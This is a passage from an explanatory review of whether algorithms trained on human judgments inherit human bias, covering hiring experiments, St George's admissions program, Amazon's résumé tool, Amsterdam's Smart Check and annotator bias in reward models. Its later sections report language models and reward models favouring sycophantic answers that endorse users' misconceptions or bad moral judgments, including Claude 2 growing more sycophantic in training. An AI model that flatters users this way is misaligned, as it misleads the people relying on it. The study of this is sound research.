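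Using past data also limited what the exploring algorithm could learn. If it chose 50 theatre graduates but the recruiters had interviewed only 5 of them, it could learn from only those 5. If those 5 were unusually good in some unrecorded way, the algorithm would overestimate the rest.

The firm's hiring decisions may not be a good measure of quality. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had job performance ratings. Among employees with performance data, those the recruiters were most likely to choose did no better than others, and possibly worse. The exploring algorithm's scores were positively related to ratings, though not always significantly.

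### Scoring recorded interviews

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studies a commercial tool trained to predict the scores that many expert raters gave to interview answers. The tool's developer had two or three experts rate each answer for qualities such as communication and composure, across more than 125,000 interviews. The tool uses only the interview transcript. A language model converts the words into numbers, and a regression turns those into a score from 0 to 5.

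Avery and colleagues advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to different kinds of interview, and 1,019 applicants recorded answers that both the tool and professional recruiters scored. The four recruiters used the same criteria as the tool but watched or listened to the recordings.

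The tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men. The recruiters scored women 0.11 lower, though that difference could be chance. The tool scored under-represented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, 0.19 higher than white and Asian applicants, while the recruiters scored them 0.14 lower. These differences changed who would have made a shortlist.

| | Everyone scored | Recruiters' top quarter | Tool's top quarter |
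|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37% | 52% |
| Under-represented minorities | 32% | 30% | 37% |

The recruiters' shortlist was closer than the tool's to the make-up of the whole group, so an auditor who expected equal selection rates would find the tool more biased than the recruiters, but in the opposite direction. Deciding which was right requires a measure of how good the candidates were.

Avery and colleagues checked the candidates' LinkedIn profiles a year later to see who had found a new job or role. A one-standard-deviation increase in the tool's score was associated with a 7 percentage point higher chance of having found one, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' score. When both scores were in the same regression, the tool's figure stayed at 7 and the recruiters' fell to 1. Both scores were weak predictors, with the tool's explaining 2% of the variation in who found a new job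 and the recruiters' explaining 0.6%.

This doesn't establish that women deserved their higher scores. Among all applicants with LinkedIn profiles, men and women with average résumé scores were about equally likely to have found a new job. But finding a job also depends on other employers, who may be prejudiced themselves. If they discriminate against women, equal success could mean that the women were better candidates.

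The recruiters' inconsistency may explain part of the tool's advantage. Their scores drifted over the day, and later scores predicted new jobs less well. They also seemed to form an opinion early, since their scores for the first question correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later one, compared with about 0.5 for the tool. A model of the judge removes this kind of noise, as Goldberg's did for clinicians.

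But the tool learned from a separate group of experts, not from the recruiters it was compared with, and the study doesn't report how those experts scored men and women. So it is unclear whether the tool reduced the bias in its training labels. The experts may have had little bias to pass on, or the recruiters may have reacted to voices and faces, which a transcript leaves out.

Many applicants never reached the scoring stage. In Avery and colleagues' 2026 experiment, 85% of people confirmed their interest when that was all they were asked to do, but only 40% completed a recorded interview, and women were 5 percentage points less likely to complete it than men. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reported an earlier experiment in which telling applicants for a web developer job that AI would assess them narrowed the gender gap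 in completed applications by 36%. In the 2026 experiment, the same information made no significant difference to the gap.

### Why the results differ

The models differed in what they learned from and how much of it they had.

| Jobs | Training label | People without interviews | Amount of training data | Effect compared with recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | received an offer | counted as failures | several hundred thousand applications | more women and minorities |
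| Consulting, finance and data, ordinary model | hired | left out | 2,617 interviewed applicants at first | more women, fewer Black and Hispanic applicants |
| Programmers, designers and content creators | experts' scores for answers | not applicable | over 125,000 interviews | more women and minorities |

Of the first two models, the consulting model was the one that selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, even though it was trained without using the screeners' rejections. The software company's model was trained with every rejected applicant labeled a failure, which on its own would suggest that it was more likely to inherit the screeners' bias.

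The reason may be what happened after screening. Black and Hispanic applicants received 9.4% of the interviews in the later period but made up under 5% of hires over the whole period, which suggests that, once interviewed, they were hired only about half as often as other applicants. They weren't simply turning offers down, because when Li and colleagues trained the ordinary model on offers instead of hires, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among its choices fell further, to less than 2%. Either biased interviewers or a real difference in how well candidates suited the jobs would produce this pattern. If the interviewers were biased, their bias would be the δ in Cowgill's theory. Once δ is large enough, no amount of noise among screeners can overcome it.

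Noise alone can't account for the difference, since the screeners in the consulting data were inconsistent too. After allowing for the type of job, a fairly lenient screener (at the 75th percentile) granted 50% more interviews than a fairly strict one (at the 25th). But noise in screening helps a model only if it produces enough examples to learn from. At a hiring rate of one in ten, the consulting model began with about 260 hires, of whom perhaps 13 were Black or Hispanic. An ordinary model is unlikely to choose people from a group with so few recorded successes. The exploration bonus raises the scores of these candidates because there are few examples of them, so more of them are interviewed.

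Selection caused fewer problems for the interview-scoring tool, because experts had scored every answer in its training data and nobody had been left out for failing an earlier stage. However, the tool can score only people who agree to record themselves.

The models also had different inputs. The consulting models' inputs included applicants' race, ethnicity and gender. When Li and colleagues withheld this information from the exploring algorithm, the Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants are common in the data, which had lowered their bonuses. Without the demographic information, their less common education and work histories counted for more. Other inputs can still act as proxies, as Amazon found when its résumé tool marked down applications containing the word "women".

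### When recruiters see the recommendation

In most firms people make the hiring decisions, so an algorithm's effect also depends on how closely they follow its recommendations. In the software experiment, Cowgill asked screeners for their opinion of candidates who had already been given an interview automatically, and told them that the algorithm had approved these candidates. The screeners agreed in 85% of cases, excluding withdrawals. Screeners who judged similar candidates without knowing the algorithm's decision approved 60%.

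That deference probably improved decisions, because the screeners' ratings added almost nothing to the algorithm's score as a predictor of who would pass. Deference can also reduce human bias. In the 2024 study, Avery and colleagues asked people working in tech to evaluate the web developer applicants. The evaluators scored women substantially lower than men when they saw names, but equally when the names were hidden. Showing the AI's scores alongside the names also removed the gap. Avery and colleagues note that AI trained on human decisions may be biased too, but they calculate that this tool would have to be substantially biased against women to leave fewer of them among the top applicants than recruitment without AI.

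Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how biased AI recommendations affect people's hiring choices. They asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates for 16 occupations. The researchers set the simulated AI's racial preferences themselves, so no model learned from human labels. People who received no recommendations, or neutral ones, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people favoured it too in up to 90% of cases. Some followed recommendations they considered poor or unimportant. First taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status made people 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against common stereotypes.

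The participants' choices were hypothetical, and a recruiter with a real vacancy to fill might check the résumés more carefully. But Cowgill's screeners were professionals, and they also changed many of their answers. If a firm later trains a new model on decisions made this way, the training data will contain fewer of the inconsistent choices that let an algorithm find good candidates whom recruiters usually reject.

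## Records of systems built from past decisions

Organisations have also built programs from past decisions and used them without running an experiment. Most of the evidence about the results comes from inquiries, journalists and the organisations' own tests. A London medical school's admissions program continued its selectors' discrimination for years. Amazon dropped a résumé tool that marked down women. In Amsterdam, a model for checking welfare applications wrongly flagged migrants and men disproportionately, whereas the caseworkers it was meant to replace had more often wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women.

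### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's, studied how he and his colleagues screened written applications and wrote a program to do the same. This first screening rejected about three-quarters of applicants. Franglen wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between selectors. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, a March 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, the school modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

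The program was a model of the judge in the same sense as Goldberg's formulas for clinicians, with the panel's grading as its decision label, although Franglen wrote the rules by hand rather than using machine learning. The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered the program's bias in November 1986 when he walked past an office where an administrator was using it. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls asking the administrator to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, and because low scores were better, the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. The administrator, William Evans, had raised the problem internally in 1984, and his manager had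 told him to keep it confidential.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission's inquiry report, published in February 1988, found that applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name and that women lost 3 points on average, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. The two penalties add up to the 18-point difference Collier saw on the screen.

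As many as 60 of the school's 2,000 or so applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. About 70% of the people interviewed received an offer. If those 60 would have received offers at the same rate, they lost about 40 offers a year because of the program.

The editorial concluded that the program reflected bias already in the system rather than introducing new bias. The bias clearly came from the selectors, since the program's author had copied them and included an explicit penalty for race. But the program's close match with the panel doesn't show that this penalty was the same size as the panel's bias. IEEE Spectrum describes the match as agreement in 90–95% of cases, which is different from a correlation. If that description is correct, the program and the panel would have disagreed about 100 to 200 of every 2,000 applicants. The program could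 therefore have rejected 60 people the panel would have interviewed, or spared some the panel would have rejected. Nobody reported the panel's own gap between groups, so the program may have inherited, amplified or reduced the bias.

Other medical schools may have discriminated more than St George's, where 12% of students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990. The Independent reported that applicants with non-European surnames were significantly less likely to be accepted at 12 of the 28 schools, but that women were at no disadvantage and discrimination had declined since 1986.

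At St George's, however, anyone could change one entry in an application and see how the score changed. Discrimination by a human panel is much harder to prove, because a selector can't judge the same application twice without remembering it. The commission could inspect the selectors' habits because the program had encoded them.

In a written answer to Parliament, printed in Hansard as *St George's Medical School* (1988), a minister said the school had accepted that the allegations were proven and had revised its admissions procedures. It had also tried to contact people who might have suffered and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The commission didn't serve a formal notice on the school, but it recommended training selectors, giving no one sole charge of any stage, and adding a question about race to the national form. Without that question, nobody could compare the racial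 makeup of a school's intake with that of its applicants.

### Amazon's résumé tool

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from one Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which cited five people familiar with the project. From 2014, an Amazon team built programs that read applicants' résumés and gave each applicant one to five stars. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), the models learned from patterns in résumés submitted over ten years, most of them from men.

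By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool was not rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. Goodman writes in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and disadvantaged candidates from certain women's colleges. The word and attendance at these colleges are both proxies for an applicant's sex.

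Amazon edited the tool to treat such terms as neutral. It gave up on the tool by early 2017 because it couldn't be sure that the tool wouldn't find other ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Another reason was apparently that the tool was returning results "almost at random", according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which carried the Reuters story. Amazon might therefore have dropped the tool even if it had treated men and women alike.

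Amazon never published the model, the size of the penalty, or the share of women among the people the model rated highly. It also never published the training label, and without that nobody can tell how the bias entered the model.

A mostly male set of résumés isn't always enough to make a hiring model penalize the word "women's", though that is the usual explanation. Suppose a company received 900 résumés from men and 100 from women and hired 10% of each group. Thirty of the women's résumés contained the word "women's", and the company hired three of those applicants. The chance of being hired would be 10% with or without the word, so a model that predicts who gets hired would have no basis for penalizing it. If recruiters had hired only one of the 30, the model would learn a penalty from their decisions.

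A program that instead looks for résumés resembling those of the 100 people hired could count the word against an applicant even if the recruiters had been fair, because the word appears in only three of those résumés. Goodman offers this kind of explanation, saying that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. Amazon's tool might have inherited its recruiters' bias or created a bias from an unbalanced set of résumés, and the published facts fit both explanations.

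### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Much better records exist for Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers look for applications that seem wrong and refer them to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted the model to take over this first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

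Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because the Dutch tax and benefits system had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal over which the national government resigned in 2021. The city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran tests on its data for them. The journalists described the project in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first published by *MIT Technology Review*, and in a technical account, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

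The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Its label, "investigation-worthy", is hard to classify as an outcome or a judgment, because it came from the results of investigations but also depended on somebody's opinion. The city admitted that its labelling was open to interpretation. The labels also existed only for people the city had investigated. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all beneficiaries.

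The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. The city dropped age and some other variables after objections from a council representing welfare recipients. That council still voted against the whole project in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

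### The bias before launch

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The table, based on Lighthouse's account, compares the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in four ways.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
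| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures. Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth, because flags on them were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men 14% more likely than women.

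The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Unlike simple inheritance, bias reversal might explain this, if caseworkers referred women and Dutch applicants on weaker grounds and so found fewer errors among them. The figures in the table fit this account for nationality, since they imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones merited investigation. But the figures would look the same if non-Dutch applicants really made more errors, or if investigators judged them more harshly. Choosing between these explanations would require investigating a random sample of applications and having someone label them without knowing the applicant's nationality.

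### Reweighting and the pilot

The team tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. Among applicants labelled investigation-worthy, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. Among the rest, they did the reverse. Almost the same share of each group was then wrongly flagged, but the gap in the fourth measure grew. Reweighting also widened a gap the team had not been looking at, between full-time parents, who had already been wrongly flagged more often, and other applicants.

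According to the city's entry in a public register of government algorithms, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. It was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. If these results had lasted, Smart Check would have been a documented case of a system built from past decisions that was less biased than the people who made the decisions before it. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claim of more equal treatment, although it lists the model as out of use.

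In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were barely more likely to be right than theirs.

Lighthouse attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which is easy to fix, and suggests that the scores were badly calibrated because the training data had an unusually high share of cases worth investigating. The change in bias is harder to explain. The same reweighted model had seemed fair on the earlier applications, so reweighting alone can't be responsible. The new applicants may have differed from the old ones, investigators may have judged them differently, or the earlier result may have been partly luck.

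Chance could also explain some of the pilot's result. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 72 men and 88 women, or 22% more women than men. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. With more wrong flags, the same percentage difference would be stronger evidence of unequal treatment.

The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable than the journalists'. It describes the bias analysis as inconclusive and the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the journalists had only totals. The city also couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Lighthouse notes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no human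 decisions on the same applications for comparison.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be sure the model didn't discriminate. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the result as a failure to build an algorithm that was fair beyond doubt. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, who had never had to meet that standard.

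### Which cases become public

These cases are weak evidence of how often trained models inherit bias, because each came to light in an unusual way. Collier happened to pass an open door, Amazon's employees talked to a reporter, and Amsterdam answered a records request that other authorities had resisted. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Similar problems may therefore have gone unnoticed elsewhere.

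Successes probably go unreported more often than failures, because people whom a program treats fairly have no reason to complain and journalists have little to write about. Suppose 100 organisations replace people with models trained on those people's decisions, and bias falls in 70 of them and rises in 30. If the public hears about half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, it will know of 15 failures and 7 successes and conclude that such models usually increase bias.

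Even a well-documented failure of a model doesn't show that the people were fairer. That requires measuring the model and the people on the same cases, as the hiring experiments did with recruiters. Of the three organisations, only Amsterdam is known to have measured its staff's bias, and it did so only because it was building a model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to the caseworkers was also a decision to accept a biased process. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

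## Annotators' biases in language and reward models

People's ratings shape language technology in two main ways. Companies that moderate comments train classifiers on examples that annotators have marked as toxic or harmless. Chatbot developers ask annotators which of two answers is better, and train the chatbot to produce answers like the preferred ones. Both kinds of rating are decision labels, so a model trained on them can learn the annotators' prejudices and tastes. Researchers have found signs of two such biases, one against African American English and one towards answers that agree with the user. Some of each bias may come from the text the models learned from before they were trained on ratings.

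### How ratings become a score

A chatbot begins as a language model that learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then show annotators pairs of answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model replaces the annotators in this last step, much as Goldberg's formulas replaced clinicians.

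Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Suppose annotators judge each answer's quality, q, but also have a constant preference for answers that agree with the user, which adds b to the appeal of every agreeing answer. Their choices then follow the same formula with q + b in place of q for those answers, and with enough data the reward model learns q + b as the score. It can't separate quality from the preference, because both make an answer win more often. If annotators choose the agreeing answer in 55% of pairs that are otherwise equal, b is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The reward model's scores also predict 55%, so it inherits the preference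 exactly.

### Dialect

Research on dialect bias in ratings began with toxicity labels. Sap and colleagues (2019) showed that toxicity labels and detectors were often biased against African American English, so tweets in the dialect were more likely to be classed as offensive. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who don't speak the dialect often perceive it as obscene. A classifier trained on their labels can learn to treat features of the dialect as signs of toxicity, even in tweets that its speakers would find harmless.

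Mire and colleagues looked for a similar bias in 17 reward models. They took 1,843 questions from a standard test, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and translated them into African American English with software. The software follows grammar and pronunciation rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. Every reward model picked the preferred answer less often after translation. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One question was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English, the reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave out a PIN, but in the translated version it scored the refusal lower.

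A reward model can be less accurate on African American English without scoring it lower, so Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same answer in that dialect and in mainstream English. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the question was in African American English, so a chatbot trained with these scores would learn to answer speakers of the dialect in mainstream English.

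The results were different for 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, most of them tweets with a mainstream rewrite. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Some of the penalty in the first test may therefore have been for awkward translation. Students who spoke the dialect rated the naturalness of similar translations 3 out of 5 on average. But the second test is also flawed, because reward models are built to score answers and the human-written texts weren't answers to any question.

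In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave ten reward models reasoning problems in both mainstream English and African American English, with the same correct answer after each version. Eight of the ten had a significant average difference in score between the dialects, but the differences were small and changed direction with the task. Scores were higher for mainstream English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning problems.

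This test changed the dialect of the question, while Mire and colleagues' comparison of scores changed the dialect of the answer. This matters because the preference formula uses only differences between answers to the same question. If every answer to a question scores one point lower, their ranking doesn't change, and neither should what the language model learns from them. But a penalty on answers in the dialect trains the language model to avoid that dialect.

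Neither audit shows that the annotators disliked African American English. Mire and colleagues found little of it in the datasets used to train reward models, and suggest that this partly explains the models' lower accuracy on it. A reward model could be unreliable on a dialect that is rare in its training data even if every label were fair.

### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied whether annotators reward it. They had a language model describe how the answers in 15,000 rated pairs differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used those features to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. People also chose truthful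 answers more often, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates valid claims from invalid ones in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose between answers as if they had asked the questions. Chatbot Arena contains votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

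| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. When one answer was more agreeable, people chose it 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. If the answers differed only in agreeableness, 59% would correspond to a bonus of 0.36 in the preference formula.

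Some of that bonus is deserved. In HH-RLHF, the gap was much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, which include users' accounts of their dealings with other people. In Chatbot Arena, it was largest where agreement was least appropriate. The overall gaps are similar, but training on Chatbot Arena would reward a model much more for endorsing a user's bad moral judgment. These figures depend on a language model's grading, which matched human judgments on about 92% of the items that Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked.

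Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) conjectures that such ratings produce the most sycophantic reward models, because people with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. The Arena figures fit the conjecture, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

Independent raters make mistakes too. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and asked crowdworkers without internet access to compare a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception with one that explained why it was wrong. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the explained correction 45% of the time. It also scored endorsements above short corrections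 without an explanation 95% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had used another reward model to select each endorsement from 4,096 attempts.

### When training enlarges the preference

A small preference that a reward model learns from annotators can become a large one in the language model trained with it. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reward model's score for the answer, and β is how strongly training pushes towards high scores.

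The annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. If a language model initially agrees with the user half the time and the answers are otherwise equally good, the model trained on these annotators' choices agrees 55% of the time when β is 1, 73% when β is 5, and 88% when β is 10. Aiming for the highest score turns a slight preference into a strong one, as the forced choices did in the face experiment.

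If corrections are better than agreeing answers by more than b, the same training makes the model less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule for questions in which the user holds a false belief. The share of agreeing answers changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share before training, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers, m₀ is the average among correcting answers, and Z is the average among all answers. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the language model almost never agrees with a false belief to begin with, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training changes little.

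Whether training makes a model agree more or less can depend on how strong the training is. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Corrections score higher on average, so weak training (β = 0.1) lowers the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 48%. Strong training (β = 2) raises it to 85%, because the model learns to produce the rare agreeing answers that score 3.

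Counting the annotators' votes also isn't enough to predict whether training will make a model more or less sycophantic. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The agreeing answer wins 54% of the comparisons overall, but the reward model gives corrections a higher average score, so weak training makes the language model less sycophantic.

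Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement. For each question containing a false belief, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers also had a language model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average and fell on the others.

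Sharma and colleagues' earlier results were also mixed. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced one kind of sycophancy, repeating users' mistakes. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that the user liked.

The experiment by Shapira and colleagues supports their prediction about direction, but it doesn't measure amplification relative to the ratings. Measuring that would require the annotators' own choices on the same questions.

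### Majority votes and minority views

The formula treats all annotators as having the same preferences. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, argues that the field wrongly treats disagreement as noise, which developers remove by majority vote or statistical methods.

Suppose a certain kind of comment offends 80% of one group and 20% of everyone else, and the group makes up a fifth of the annotators. A randomly chosen annotator will mark such a comment offensive 32% of the time. If five annotators vote on each comment, the majority will mark it offensive 19% of the time, and if 25 vote, 3% of the time. Adding annotators removes careless errors, but here it also removes nearly all trace of the group's opinion from the labels, so a classifier trained on them cannot learn that anyone objected.

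Disagreement of this kind is common. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, examined four collections of ratings for hate speech, violence, offensiveness and unacceptable comments. Individual annotators differed from the majority between 26% and 47% of the time. All annotators agreed on 36% of the messages in one collection but on 11% or fewer in the others. The ratings used four- or five-point scales, so many of these differences may be small.

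A reward model can learn from every annotator's choice rather than only the majority's, but training a language model on its scores can then have much the same effect as a majority vote. If annotators split 68 to 32 between two answers, the reward model can reproduce that split. A language model that starts with no preference between the answers and is trained on the reward model's scores with β at 5 will give the majority's choice 98% of the time.

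Some minority views disappear before anyone combines the ratings. A review by Munir and colleagues says that projects often select annotators for speed, past accuracy and low disagreement with others. Workers in insecure jobs may also give the rating they think the client wants, to avoid losing pay. The choice of annotators matters because research cited in the review found that people were significantly more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group.

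Pooling ratings is more useful when the question has a factual answer. Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling more people's preferences to make reward models less sycophantic, since individual raters sometimes fail to recognise a misconception. Pooling won't help if most of the raters share the misconception.

### Bias that comes before the ratings

A language model may acquire a bias in pretraining, before annotators rate anything. Lai and colleagues suggest this explains differences they found between demographic groups. They had four language models from Meta and Alibaba rate the messages in their four collections, and looked for "ghost predictions", ratings that no human annotator had given. They used these to profile how each model diverged from human ratings. They compared the profiles with those of individual annotators in one collection, and counted how many members of each of ten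 demographic groups were in the quarter of annotators most similar to each model.

If group membership made no difference, the share would be about 25% in every group. With profiles from the other three collections, the share was 21% to 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, and 28% to 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. These figures were nearly the same for all four models, so Lai and colleagues infer that the cause is probably bias common to the models' pretraining texts.

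The study doesn't test that inference, because all four models had already been trained to follow instructions and weren't compared with versions that had only been pretrained. The models' similar results could also come from the method, which reduces every model and annotator to three numbers. When the profiles came from the same collection as the annotators, the most and least similar groups differed between models. The gaps are also small. With 169 men in the sub-Saharan group, a share that far below 25% would occur by chance about one time in six, and the study compared ten groups.

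Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, separated the effect of the starting model from the effect of the ratings. They trained reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, changing only whether the starting model was Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They then had the reward models score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma version did, and words about love and relationships lower. Pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, which had not been trained on any ratings, showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave such words.

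The ratings also affected the gap between the two reward models. When they were trained on a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. On a second dataset, offsetting the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. The experiment tested words about values, so it doesn't show how much of a dialect penalty or a preference for agreement comes from pretraining.

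Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead kept the starting model fixed and varied the ratings, which came from an AI judge rather than people. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, they trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with the judge told to reward the value and the other with the judge told to reward its opposite. For social harmony, the judge was told to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, the models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites. The difference after ten steps was 0.3 percentage points.

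Ratings can therefore make a model more sycophantic, and replacing human annotators with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent it. However, the researchers picked values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random increased agreement in some cases and decreased it in others.

The evidence on pretraining is less direct for the two biases in question. Elle tested nine models that had only been pretrained, and all of them were worse at predicting problems written in African American English than the same problems in mainstream English. On average, they gave each word or word fragment in the dialect version a probability about 43% lower. This disadvantage exists before annotators rate any answers, but Elle didn't train any models, so the study can't show how much of it carries over into reward scores. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning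 and concluded that earlier stages of training probably contribute to it.

### The claim that language models exaggerate human bias

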